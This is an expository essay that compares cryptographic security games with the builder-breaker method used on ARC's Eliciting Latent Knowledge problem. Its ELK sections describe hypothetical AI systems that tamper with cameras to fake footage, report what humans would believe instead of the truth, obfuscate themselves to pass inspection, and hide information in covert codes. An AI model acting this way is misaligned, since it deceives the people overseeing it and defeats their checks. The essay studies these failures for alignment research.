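# Stating alignment problems as cryptographic-style adversarial games

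## How cryptography defines security by a game

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping information secret, or safe from tampering, while someone tries to defeat them. Cryptographers usually define what a method must withstand with a **security game**, a precisely specified contest between a challenger and an adversary. The game's winning condition defines what counts as a break, and a method is secure if no efficient adversary does much better in the game than guessing. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have adapted this format to their own problems, at first loosely, with one player proposing a way to train a system and the other describing how it could fail. Whether the format is useful for alignment depends on which of its features make it useful in cryptography.

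### The parts of a game

In *Sequences of Games*, a tutorial on security proofs, Shoup (2004) treats the challenger and the adversary as probabilistic algorithms that exchange messages. The challenger runs the scheme honestly, and the adversary can be any efficient algorithm. The rules fix what the adversary sees, what it may ask for and which event counts as a win. Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, uses signature schemes to show what a definition must specify. The adversary may collect valid signatures on messages of its choice, one after another, and it wins if it produces a valid signature on any message the signer never signed, even a useless one.

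In many games the adversary must guess a hidden bit. Random guessing wins half the time, so the measure of success is the **advantage**, the distance between the adversary's probability of winning and 1/2.

The meanings of "efficient" and "much better" depend on the security parameter, a whole number n (roughly, the length of the key) that the designer can raise at will. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. An advantage is negligible if, for every fixed c, it eventually stays below 1/n^c as n grows. So 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n^10 is not, even though it is only 10^−20 at n = 100. Naor prefers to use three explicit numbers, n, t and ε, and to require that no adversary running for time t succeeds on instances of size n with probability above ε. He calls the choice a matter of style, but anyone choosing a key length will want the explicit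 numbers.

The rules also set the order in which the players choose. The designer publishes the scheme first, so the adversary can exploit every detail of it. Order matters within the game too, as the standard example shows.

### Encryption under chosen plaintexts

Shoup gives the game for public-key encryption in four moves.

1. The challenger generates a public key, with which anyone can encrypt, and a secret key, which decrypts. It hands the public key to the adversary.
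2. The adversary picks two messages of equal length, m0 and m1, and sends them to the challenger.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin b, encrypts m0 or m1 accordingly, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The adversary outputs a guess at b.

The attack is one of chosen plaintexts because the adversary, holding the public key, can encrypt anything it likes at any point. (In the version for secret-key encryption it holds no key, and the challenger encrypts messages for it on request.)

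The game would be weaker if the adversary had to choose its two messages before seeing the public key. Suppose we modify a secure scheme so that it sends the message unencrypted whenever the message equals the public key. An adversary that chooses its messages before seeing the key will almost never choose the key itself, so the modified scheme passes the weaker game. In the game above, the adversary reads the key, submits it as m0 and wins every time.

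Deterministic encryption, which always produces the same ciphertext for a given message and key, is insecure under this definition. The adversary obtains encryptions of both m0 and m1, compares them with the ciphertext from the third move, and names the message whose encryption matches. It is never wrong, so its advantage is 1/2, the largest possible. The attack works no matter how hard the ciphertext is to decrypt. It also works outside the game. An eavesdropper who knows that a sealed bid is either 40 or 50 can identify the bid by comparing its ciphertext with encryptions of both numbers.

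A secure scheme must therefore use randomness when it encrypts, and a few random bits are not enough. With 20 random bits, each message has about a million possible ciphertexts, so an adversary that encrypts m0 several million times will very probably produce the target ciphertext if the challenger encrypted m0. The number of possible ciphertexts per message must grow faster than every polynomial in n, but even that is not sufficient. The full requirement is that, for any two messages an efficient adversary can find, the distributions of their ciphertexts are **computationally indistinguishable**, meaning that no polynomial-time test can tell samples of one from samples of the other noticeably better than chance.

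### Reductions and hybrid arguments

Nobody can yet prove outright that a scheme meets this requirement, because there is no known way to prove that the relevant problems are hard. Cryptographers instead prove that the scheme meets it if some problem believed to be hard really is hard. They do this with a **reduction**, which turns any adversary that wins the game into an algorithm that solves that problem.

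Shoup's first example is the ElGamal scheme. It works in a group of prime order, a finite set whose elements can be multiplied and are all powers of a fixed element g. The secret key is a random exponent x, and the public key is g^x. To encrypt m, the sender picks a fresh random y and sends g^y and g^(xy)·m. The receiver raises g^y to the power x to get g^(xy), then divides it out to recover m. The hard problem, called Decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH), is to tell triples of the form (g^x, g^y, g^(xy)) from triples (g^x, g^y, g^z) in which z is random and independent of x and y.

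Suppose some efficient adversary wins the encryption game against ElGamal 60% of the time. An algorithm for the DDH problem can use this adversary as a subroutine. Given a triple, the algorithm plays the challenger and gives the adversary the first element as the public key. The adversary replies with two messages, m0 and m1. The algorithm tosses a coin to choose one, multiplies it by the third element of the triple, and returns the product along with the second element. If the adversary guesses the coin toss correctly, the algorithm outputs 1; otherwise it outputs 0.

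When the triple is genuine, the adversary is playing exactly the encryption game, and the algorithm outputs 1 with probability 0.6. When it is not, the message has been multiplied by a random group element, so the product is uniformly random and gives the adversary no information about the message. The algorithm then outputs 1 with probability 0.5. The difference of 0.1 is both the adversary's advantage in the encryption game and the algorithm's advantage against DDH. If DDH is hard, no such adversary exists.

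A **hybrid argument** extends the method to differences too large for one step. For example, the game covers one message, but people encrypt many. In a game that covers k messages, the adversary submits two lists of k messages and receives encryptions of every message on one of the lists.

1. Between the two cases, place a row of mixtures. In mixture i, the first i ciphertexts come from the second list and the rest from the first, so mixture 0 is purely the first list and mixture k purely the second.
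2. Let p_i be the probability that the adversary outputs 1 when it sees mixture i. The total difference p_k − p_0 is the sum of k small differences between neighbours.
3. Neighbouring mixtures differ in a single ciphertext. A player of the one-message game can pick a position i at random, submit the two messages that stand there, put the challenger's ciphertext in that position, and make all the others with the public key.
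4. Averaged over the positions, this player's advantage is 1/k of the list adversary's.

Since k is at most polynomial in n, a scheme that holds adversaries to negligible advantage in the one-message game also does so in the k-message game. But the factor k can still weaken the guarantee in practice. If the one-message bound is 2^−60 and k is 2^30, about a billion messages, the k-message bound is 2^−30.

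Shoup organises whole proofs as chains of this sort, starting with the real attack and ending with a game that the adversary clearly cannot win. He adds a second kind of link, between games that run identically unless some failure event happens. The adversary's chances of winning two such games differ by at most the probability of that event.

### Three further notions

A **one-way function** is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find any input that maps to f(x), except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate.

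A **pseudorandom function** is a keyed function that an adversary cannot tell apart from a function that assigns every input an independent random output. The key is chosen at random, and the adversary may query the function at any inputs it likes.

**Indistinguishability obfuscation** applies the same idea to programs. An obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. It is secure if, for any two programs of equal size that compute the same function, the rewritten versions are computationally indistinguishable. This is weaker than hiding everything about how a program works, because a reader who cannot tell which of two equivalent programs was the original may still learn whatever the two have in common.

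### What the form gave the field

The encryption game goes back to *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, where Goldwasser and Micali (1982) asked that an adversary with the ciphertext and full knowledge of the algorithm learn nothing about the message. The journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984), gives a proof for every message space and every probability distribution on it, under a stated assumption about what is hard to compute.

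Goldwasser and Micali also had a broader definition, semantic security, under which whatever an efficient adversary can work out about a message from its ciphertext, it could have worked out nearly as well without the ciphertext. This is equivalent to requiring that the adversary can't tell two chosen messages apart, though that looks like a narrower requirement. Other researchers could study both definitions without asking the inventors what the words meant. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, compared them with a third, by Yao, and Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, replaced the original proof of equivalence with a much simpler one.

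A proof can also combine several assumptions. Users mostly want to encrypt strings of bits, so a variant of ElGamal hashes the group element first. Shoup proves that an adversary's advantage against this variant is at most the sum of two terms, one for breaking DDH and one for telling the hash output from random bits. Researchers can study either assumption without thinking about encryption. The method can also settle questions about ciphers already in use. *Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs and the Security of Triple Encryption* (Bellare and Rogaway, 2006) shows that with triple encryption under three keys, at the key and block sizes of the old DES standard, an adversary's advantage stays small until it has made about 2^78 queries. The proof treats the underlying cipher as ideal, although no real cipher is ideal.

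Naor instead wanted a way to show that a claim is false. He opens with a cryptographer, Alice, who presents a new signature scheme that rests on an assumption barely weaker than the claim that the scheme is secure. To separate such assumptions from better ones, he asks how an outsider could show that an assumption is false. Ideally, the designer publishes a small random challenge that somebody can solve if the assumption is false, and anyone can check the solution. He sorts assumptions by how much computation it takes to check a solution, where ε is the success probability that the assumption rules out.

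| Class | What it takes to check a claimed break | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiently falsifiable | Little work, even for tiny ε | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | Work that grows with 1/ε | The RSA problem is hard |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Possibly running the attacker's own program | A given keyed function is pseudorandom |
| None of these | No known procedure | Knowledge of exponent |

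The last entry is the assumption that for every program that outputs a certain kind of pair of numbers, there is a second program that outputs the same pair together with the secret exponent behind it. The statement is formal, but because of the order of its quantifiers ("for every program there is another"), a critic could refute it only by showing that for some program no second program exists, and there is no evident test for that.

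On this account, a security proof is most useful when it moves a claim up the table. A proposed pseudorandom function is ordinarily in the third row, but the construction by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, when built from a one-way permutation (a one-way function that only rearranges its inputs), rests on an assumption in the top row. Naor admits that his scale ignores how long and how hard people have tried to break an assumption, which is a large part of why anyone trusts that factoring is hard.

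### The attacks a game leaves out

A proof covers only the attacks that its game models, a limitation that Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have stressed for years. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often misleads. The *Journal of Cryptology* printed the paper under a new heading, "position papers", with an *Editor's Note* (2007) acknowledging that some cryptographers thought it unsuitable for the journal. In *Another Look at Security Definitions*, Koblitz and Menezes (2011) argued that a security definition can be elegant and still omit many types of attack.

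Koblitz and Menezes give their best example in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), a survey of their critiques. Two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on an elliptic curve, each a pair of coordinates (x, y). Both devices then display a six-digit number computed from the exchange, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. Yehuda Lindell published a proof in 2009 that this procedure is secure, and Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it nine years later. The six digits depended only on the x-coordinates, so an attacker in the middle could replace each y with zero without changing the displayed numbers. With probability 1/4, both devices then arrived at the key 0, which the attacker knew. Lindell's proof treated the points as elements of an abstract group and assumed that the six digits were computed from whole elements. That version of the protocol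 would have detected the attack, but it was not the version the devices ran.

*On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) answered the earlier critique sharply. It argues that when schemes with security proofs are broken, the fault lies in what people chose to prove. Under one old definition, a scheme was secure if nobody could recover the key, so a "scheme" that ignored the key and sent the message unencrypted would qualify. Another definition required only that nobody could recover the whole message, so a scheme that left half of it readable would qualify. When schemes proven to meet definitions like these were broken, some people blamed the proofs. Goldreich instead wants more rigour, starting with the choice of definition. The adversary acts after the designer has finished and will do things the designer did not foresee, so the designer can justify assumptions only about its computing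 power, not its strategy. *Anomalous Look at Provable Security* (Wikström, 2019) also holds that the approach is sound, provided that people choose their assumptions carefully.

Goldreich is right about where the fault lies, and the Bluetooth case supports him, because the proof was stated exactly enough for others to identify where it differed from the product. But this does little to help a designer tell in advance whether a definition is bad. Even the mature definitions have been slow to settle. Koblitz and Menezes report that three cryptographers found discrepancies in the standard notion of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks as late as 2009. The critics still grant that a proof rules out whole categories of attack and lets testers concentrate on the rest.

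### A game from machine learning

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. Research on the subject has mostly used one simple game, which hundreds of papers adopted. The adversary receives a correctly classified image, may change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, and wins if the classifier's output changes. The rules are exact, anyone can attack another researcher's defence, and researchers can vary the size of the permitted change or how it is measured.

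Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers are limited by these rules and found few convincing cases. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and doesn't need to make imperceptible changes to an image that somebody else picked. They recommended that researchers start with the attacker's goals, knowledge and possible actions, and derive the rules from those.

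### Four tests of a usable definition

Taken together, these cases suggest what to ask of a proposed game, in cryptography or outside it.

1. **It is stated without appeal to judgement.** Two people who watch the same play must agree on who won.
2. **Outsiders have proved or refuted something with it.** Being formal is not enough for this, as the knowledge-of-exponent assumption makes plain.
3. **Its rules can be varied and the variants compared.** Cryptographers learned a good deal about encryption by asking what changes when the adversary may also request decryptions, or must choose its messages earlier.
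4. **Winning it bears on the real threat.** The small-perturbation game does well on the other three counts and poorly on this one.

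## Builder and breaker: the search for a way to elicit latent knowledge

Paul Christiano's method for alignment research has a designer and an adversary, like a security game, but its rules are much looser. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) says he alternates between two tasks. He thinks of an algorithm for training an AI system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which that algorithm produces "egregious misalignment", his term for a system strategically deceiving its developers and resisting their attempts to correct it. If he succeeds, he looks for a new algorithm that would not fail in that way.

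Nancy Lynch, who works on the theory of distributed computing, has described a similar habit among people who prove tasks impossible. She and her colleagues would work on the impossibility proof until they got stuck, then look for an algorithm that performed the task, and switch back when they got stuck again. She warned that anyone who works only on the impossibility proof may be trying to prove something false. Christiano can also succeed in either direction, by finding an algorithm for which he can't tell a failure story or by combining his failure stories into a general account of why alignment could be impossible.

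### What counts as a failure story

In one of his examples, a developer trains a model to predict what cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system searches for actions with high predicted ratings. In the failure story, the first model comes to represent the world better than the raters understand it. Some possible plans involve taking control of the cameras through steps that no rater could follow, then showing the raters fake footage. Fake footage can look better than any real outcome, so the search selects one of these plans.

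Christiano thinks something like this will probably happen eventually, though it is far from certain. The story only has to be consistent with what he knows about the world, because he wants a solution that works in the **worst case**, meaning every case the rules allow, however unlikely. Most proposals for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how that changes as they grow, which nobody knows for systems that don't exist yet. A worst-case method would not depend on these facts. He also expects work on this harder problem to go faster, because finding one story of failure usually takes less effort than working out how an algorithm behaves in practice. The stories can also use toy examples, since a worst-case method has to handle those too. In 2021 he put the chance of finding an algorithm that survives this search for failures at 25–50%.

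The algorithm must also be competitive, because a system that did nothing would never deceive anyone. Christiano compares it with an "unaligned benchmark", the system a developer would build without worrying about alignment. The aligned version must be about as useful and cost only a little more to train and run. Otherwise, other developers would have a strong reason to build the benchmark instead. So a story in which the aligned version falls far behind rules out an algorithm, just as a story about deception does. Christiano expects experiments will have to settle some of this, because theory may show that the extra cost has a limit without showing whether the aligned system costs 1.01 times as much as the benchmark or 101 times as much.

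To judge whether a story is plausible, Christiano adds detail until he finds an inconsistency or the story starts to look consistent. He tried this on a story in which imitative generalisation fails, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to make good predictions. In the story, the best model simulates everything atom by atom and reads the training data off the simulated computer that stores it. People who adopted this model could predict the data without learning which atoms make up a person. The story was inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But a weaker version was enough, in which the model takes shortcuts in reasoning about much of the world, as any real model must, and still uses concepts unfamiliar to people. He could find nothing wrong with this version, so he went back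 to changing the algorithm.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how to tell when a story is good enough. Christiano replied that he counts a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. Shah then offered an all-purpose story in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the system learns a rule that fails in it, and the circumstance arises. He asked what rules that story out. Christiano said he would start from such a story and press for details, but only a limited number of times. He agreed that knowing when to stop takes discretion. Shah liked the method but did not think he could apply it himself.

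### The diamond in the vault

The method became widely known through the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) called the method's two roles the **builder** and the **breaker** and played them against each other over many rounds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation, published the report.

The setting is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The system's predictor uses the current video and a possible series of actions to predict the video that would follow. As in the earlier example, people judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking ones. Some of these actions may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper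 with the camera.

If the predictor correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, its internal calculation must reflect the hacking in some way. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the system to reveal this information when asked plain questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The answers come from the **reporter**, a second output attached to the predictor, with access to its internal calculation. The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully where they are not.

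To say exactly how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables with probabilities attached, in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Inference means fixing the observed variables and calculating probabilities for the rest. The predictor fixes the current video and the actions, infers everything else, and reads off the later video. A human judge sees both videos and the actions, and infers the rest in a net with different variables.

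Two reporters matter in what follows.

- The **direct translator** calculates each variable in the human net from the variables in the predictor's net. Suppose people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and picks the matching human category.
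- The **human simulator** takes only the two videos and the actions from the predictor. It then runs the human inference on them and outputs what a person who saw those videos would believe.

If z is the predictor's internal state and v is what the human judge sees, the translator outputs T(z) and the simulator outputs H(v). The training labels are also H(v), because people produced them by looking at v. T(z) and H(v) can agree throughout training and then differ.

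| Case | What happens | Label or human belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training 1 | The doors lock and the robber gives up | Diamond present | Present | Present |
| Training 2 | The robber carries the diamond out in plain view | Diamond gone | Gone | Gone |
| Training 3 | The robber visibly tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes the diamond | Diamond gone | Gone | Gone |
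| In use | The system's plan corrupts the camera's memory through a fault unknown to people, and the diamond disappears | Diamond present | Gone | Present |

Training 3 includes tampering, so adding cases of tampering that people can see does not help. Neither reporter makes errors on the training cases, so the data does not favour either one. If people mislabel even one case, the data favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. If training produces the simulator, searching for plans that get a good answer will again reward tampering.

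Real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues accept this, but they see no reason why a method that works on messy predictors should fail on a tidy one. Under worst-case rules, a counterexample based on a Bayes net also counts as long as a predictor could work that way.

### Changing the training data

The builder starts a round by proposing a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, in effect a possible world, and the builder says what the desired reporter would do there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible or ask for more detail. If that fails, the builder has to propose another strategy.

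To win, the breaker must show that the model understands the question and knows the correct answer but gives a clearly wrong one. Christiano and colleagues exclude borderline cases, such as whether something assembled from scratch to look like a strawberry is really a strawberry. The missing diamond qualifies because anyone who knew what had happened would give the same answer.

The human simulator defeats the simple strategy of training on easy questions. The builder next proposes having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer now makes mistakes in training, which solves the previous problem. The breaker responds with a better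 simulator, which does the best inference it can in the human net and effectively checks all hundred flaws. It gets the operator's cases right except when they also mislead the predictor, and in those cases the translator is wrong too. The better simulator still fails on an attack that exploits something about transistors that no human knows.

So the builder tries to expand what people know. AI assistants could run experiments, find arguments and explain the results, and the operator could then create and label cases that nobody could have understood before. Such proposals have serious problems, notably how to make the assistants trustworthy, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these are solved. The breaker replies that gradient descent, which trained the predictor by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge more efficiently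 than any process that people can follow. A network that predicts how proteins fold could take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A competitive method cannot use that much extra compute, so the predictor will use some facts that the assisted humans have not learned. A simulator of the assisted humans will miss attacks that depend on those facts.

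The builder could avoid this gap with imitative generalisation, in which people adopt the best-predicting Bayes net that the same budget could find instead of waiting for science to advance. The breaker replies that the best net may contain nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". People who used it could predict the video perfectly and still not know how to label anything except the video. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching people's concepts to the net's ontology identification, and the rest of their exchanges are about it.

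### Penalising the wrong reporter

Even if the two reporters fit the data equally well, their internal workings might distinguish them. Training would then minimise the error on the labels plus a penalty based on those workings. Since the errors are equal, training would favour the reporter with the lower penalty, so the builder needs to find a penalty that is lower for the direct translator.

1. **Complexity.** The simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, while the translator needs only a rule for computing each human concept from the predictor's variables. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator. The breaker makes the predictor's net larger. The simulator stays the same size, because it depends on the human net, but the translator may need longer and longer rules, for example to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and from there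 to the number of people in a room. Past some point it is the more complex of the two.

2. **Computation time.** The simulator must run inference in the human net to answer even one question. The translator can look up results that the predictor has already calculated, and this advantage may grow with the predictor. The breaker's reply is that inference in the human net might be easy on the cases used in training, whereas looking anything up in a net with 10^13 variables could be slow. Inference cannot be easy in general, since it would include breaking encryption, but an encrypted message would defeat the translator as well. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this strategy than about any they had considered up to that point, and left open whether a clever choice of training cases could rescue it.

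3. **Reading late results.** The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor calculates last. The builder therefore charges the reporter for all the computation behind whatever it reads, as well as for its own. In most thefts the translator can stop once the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone. The simulator has to wait to learn whether some later clue, such as a tear in a fake backdrop, will give the theft away. The breaker invents a robber who first tampers with the camera and goes on to steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has failed, it is already certain what people will believe, though not yet whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can settle either question will answer "safe".

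4. **Working with many predictors.** A translator is like a dictionary for one particular language. It might decide whether a diamond is present by testing whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would be meaningless in a different predictor. The simulator works with any predictor that represents the videos in the same way. The builder therefore adds a penalty that rises with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. The breaker describes a simulator that first checks whether it has the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers if it does not. It works with only one predictor, so it avoids the penalty. It does have to store a description of that predictor, but the description may be short even when the predictor is enormous, as the laws of physics are short compared with a simulation of every atom.

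5. **Consistency across cases.** People could compare answers. If two situations are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, they should be suspicious. The breaker proposes a reporter that works out which answers will pass such checks. Christiano and colleagues doubt that any set of checks could exclude every false but consistent account. They also admit that their argument here is far from watertight, and that some consistency check may yet make honesty the cheaper option.

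Some of the breaker's answers are stronger than others. The breaker defeats the complexity penalty by pointing out that translation may have no upper limit on its complexity, while the human model has a fixed size. Its answers to computation time and consistency depend on certain problems being easy for the simulator, which nobody has shown.

The breaker's counterexamples also accumulate. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine properties that a test case may have all at once. For instance, the predictor's net can be far larger than the human's but have a shorter description, and some tampering can remain undetectable whatever anyone does afterwards. A new strategy must work when all nine properties hold, or the builder must argue that some of them cannot hold together.

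### The prize contest

ARC used this list to open the game to outsiders in early 2022. It offered $5,000 for any strategy that handled every counterexample so far, and up to $50,000 for one that was new and promising or that required a new idea to break. An entry could win without solving ELK, as long as it forced the breaker to add something to the test case. ARC warned in the announcement that the rules were not fully precise and that it would award prizes at its discretion.

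The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The main families of proposal covered about 90% of the entries. The table lists seven of these families, with the breaker's answer to each.

| Builder's idea | Breaker's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Reward answers that vary even when the video stays the same | The reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and describes any world that fits the video |
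| Penalise a reporter that helps another model predict human behaviour | An obfuscated human simulator |
| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | The answers carry information in a hidden code |
| Penalise answers that jump when the predictor's state barely changes | The state may be a list of sentences, in which adding "not" is a tiny change |
| Show the reporter only a few parts of the predictor, or a compressed version | Less information may be needed to work out what people will believe than what is true |
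| Use the reporter to alter the predictor's state, and check whether the consequences make sense | The reporter treats signs of alteration as instructions about which answers to give |
| Train a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors | A new predictor may add a wholly different way of predicting, for which simulation is easier than translation |

For the obfuscated human simulator, the builder starts from the fact that the simulator contains a model of human judgement, which the translator need not. A second network could therefore use the reporter's internal calculations to try to predict how people behave, including how they answer questions they are unsure about. If access to the reporter makes this easier, the reporter is probably a human simulator, and training should penalise it. Other entries proposed measuring how much the reporter would have to change to predict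 people well, or looking for structural similarities between the reporter and a known model of people.

The breaker imagines applying **obfuscation** to the human simulator, so that it gives the same answers but nobody can feasibly read its workings. The second network can then extract nothing useful from the reporter's calculations, because untangling them could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. So the test finds no sign of a human model, just as it would with an honest translator. Obfuscation makes the reporter larger and slower. But if simulation was much simpler and faster than translation, the obfuscated simulator is still simpler and faster than the translator, so penalties on complexity and time still favour it.

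ARC points out that many researchers think indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, and that an outsider could do little with a reporter obfuscated this way except run it and look at its answers. Simpler kinds of obfuscation would be enough to defeat the concrete proposals ARC received. Obfuscation also defeats an improved version of the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. In that version, the builder also penalises reporters that are easy to adapt to other predictors, but an obfuscated reporter is hard to adapt.

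The argument shows that an obfuscated simulator could exist and score better than the translator, not that training would produce one. Under worst-case rules, that possibility is enough for a counterexample. The argument applies to every strategy that inspects a reporter for traces of a human model without guaranteeing that it can find them. The breaker does not need to know the details of the inspection in advance.

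The largest group of winners, 16 of the entries that ARC credits by name, proposed training the reporter to be useful to another AI, which might, for example, use the answers to guess the predictor's internal state. ARC gave only an honourable mention to proposals that could be defeated by a simple code, such as one that varied the wording of answers without changing their meaning. Some entrants prevented this by restricting the possible answers and checking them against each other. The breaker then had to hide the code in true-or-false details that the checks did not constrain, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC thought that relying on such details required a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it awarded these entries prizes.

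This gives the game a rough measure of progress. A strategy is better if the breaker needs stronger assumptions to defeat it, much as a cryptographic scheme is better if it rests on a weaker assumption. But only ARC's judges could decide which assumptions were substantial. They acknowledged that many decisions were close and that their standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. They were pleased with the quality of the entries and found that most explored approaches ARC had also considered.

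### How it differs from a security game

The builder-breaker game resembles the encryption game in its order of moves, but less so in other ways. The builder commits to a strategy and the breaker can then exploit every detail of it, just as an encryption attacker sees the public key before choosing any messages.

In the encryption game, the adversary is limited to polynomial time and receives only what the rules list. The breaker can choose how the predictor works, how people think, how clever the robbers are and which of several equally good reporters the training produces, provided only that the whole story is consistent with what the players know about the world. The limits on computation mostly constrain the builder, who has to stay competitive, although the breaker's bad reporter must also use little enough computation for training to favor it.

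The builder-breaker game also has no equivalent of advantage, the amount by which an adversary beats guessing. A cryptographer can ignore an attack that works with probability 2^−80, but a breaker can win by describing an equally improbable world, provided it is plausible in Christiano's sense.

The referee in ELK has to judge whether a story is plausible and whether the model really "knew" the right answer, whereas nobody has to judge whether the adversary in the encryption game guessed the coin toss correctly. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition of the problem until somebody solves it, and they write that until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They find this unsatisfying, but point out that existing strategies fail even in cases where nobody doubts what the model knows. That is a fair defence of relying on judgment about knowledge, but it doesn't help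 with judging plausibility, which is where Shah could not tell who had won.

The largest difference is in how much a strategy's survival shows. The proof for ElGamal encryption covers every efficient attack, including those nobody has imagined, because any successful attack would solve the Diffie-Hellman problem. The builder-breaker game has no such reduction, so a surviving strategy has withstood only the failure stories people have thought of so far. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects at best some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a failure story. Confidence that factoring is hard also rests on years of failed attempts, but anyone can check a claimed factorization by multiplying the factors, while a breaker's story has no check that simple.

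The breaker's victories are more solid than the builder's. For example, the breaker argues that if translation is more complex than simulation, a penalty on complexity will favour simulation. This is almost a theorem, and someone who defined its terms could prove it. The Alignment Research Center describes the main contribution similarly in *ARC's first technical report*, as many possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem looks hard.

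Christiano defends this imprecision by arguing that cryptography began the same way. Early cryptographers told stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. He concedes that most areas of theoretical computer science leave this stage quickly, but attributes this partly to theorists' growing unwillingness to do work that is hard to formalise. He adds that very few people work on alignment in his way, so it is not clear that the field has taken unusually long. He also acknowledges that a theorist can specify every edge of a difficult graph but can never fully specify a story about the world. The precedent shows that informal games can lead to formal ones, but it is weak evidence that this one will, since we remember cryptography because its definitions worked.

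### Replacing the worst case with probabilities

Abram Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, keeps the two roles but treats the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, but the builder guards against rejecting good plans while the breaker guards against accepting bad ones. The builder must argue that a plan is safe using as few assumptions as possible, all explicit and plausible. The breaker can challenge an assumption or describe a case where the plan fails even though every assumption holds.

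In this version the builder may argue that a plan will *probably* work, and the players then have to estimate how likely each counterexample is. Suppose the builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker replies that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore it. Demski adds that an improbable counterexample can still be serious when the breaker could clearly produce many more like it, because the chance that at least one of them occurs may be high.

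Demski also suggests measuring a plan's safety margin by counting how many assumptions could fail and still leave at least one argument for its safety intact. With three assumptions and three arguments, each relying on a different pair of assumptions, one argument still holds if any single assumption is false, so the margin is 1. A plan with only one argument has a margin of 0. He warns that people could inflate the number by accepting weak arguments.

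This version drops the worst-case requirement that let Christiano ignore how likely a story is. It needs probabilities for events such as "training produces a human simulator", and nobody has a reliable way to estimate them. It does bring the method closer to a security proof in one respect, because the assumptions would be explicit in a finished argument and other people could examine each one separately.

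### Counterexamples and experiments

In the comments on Demski's post, the alignment researcher TurnTrout complained that the method leads people to accept one speculative danger after another, until they are searching a tiny and contorted part of the space of solutions. He gave the example of rewarding an AI for approaching a diamond. The AI might learn to value diamonds, or it might learn to model the training process and pursue reward for its own sake. He thought the outcome depended on details of how networks learn, and suggested experiments that could narrow down the answer. In his experience, players of the game instead conclude that basic reinforcement learning (training by reward) cannot work, and try to design something complicated.

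Demski replied that nothing in the rules encourages this. A builder told that a system might model its training process can dispute the claim or test it. TurnTrout accepted the distinction and said he was criticising how people usually practise the method. They still disagreed about what experiments can show. Demski doubted that results from today's networks would carry over to much more capable ones, and compared relying on those results to guessing what lies beyond the next hill by studying the ground on this side.

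The best argument for this method is that it saves time. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. They can also examine failures that current models are too weak to exhibit. If a strategy fails against a simple Bayes net, its inventor learns this in an afternoon, before anyone has collected data or trained a model. The method also leaves room for experiments. In *My research methodology*, Christiano wants theoretical and applied work to proceed in parallel, and gives perhaps a 50% chance that no major theoretical insight is coming and only empirical work matters.

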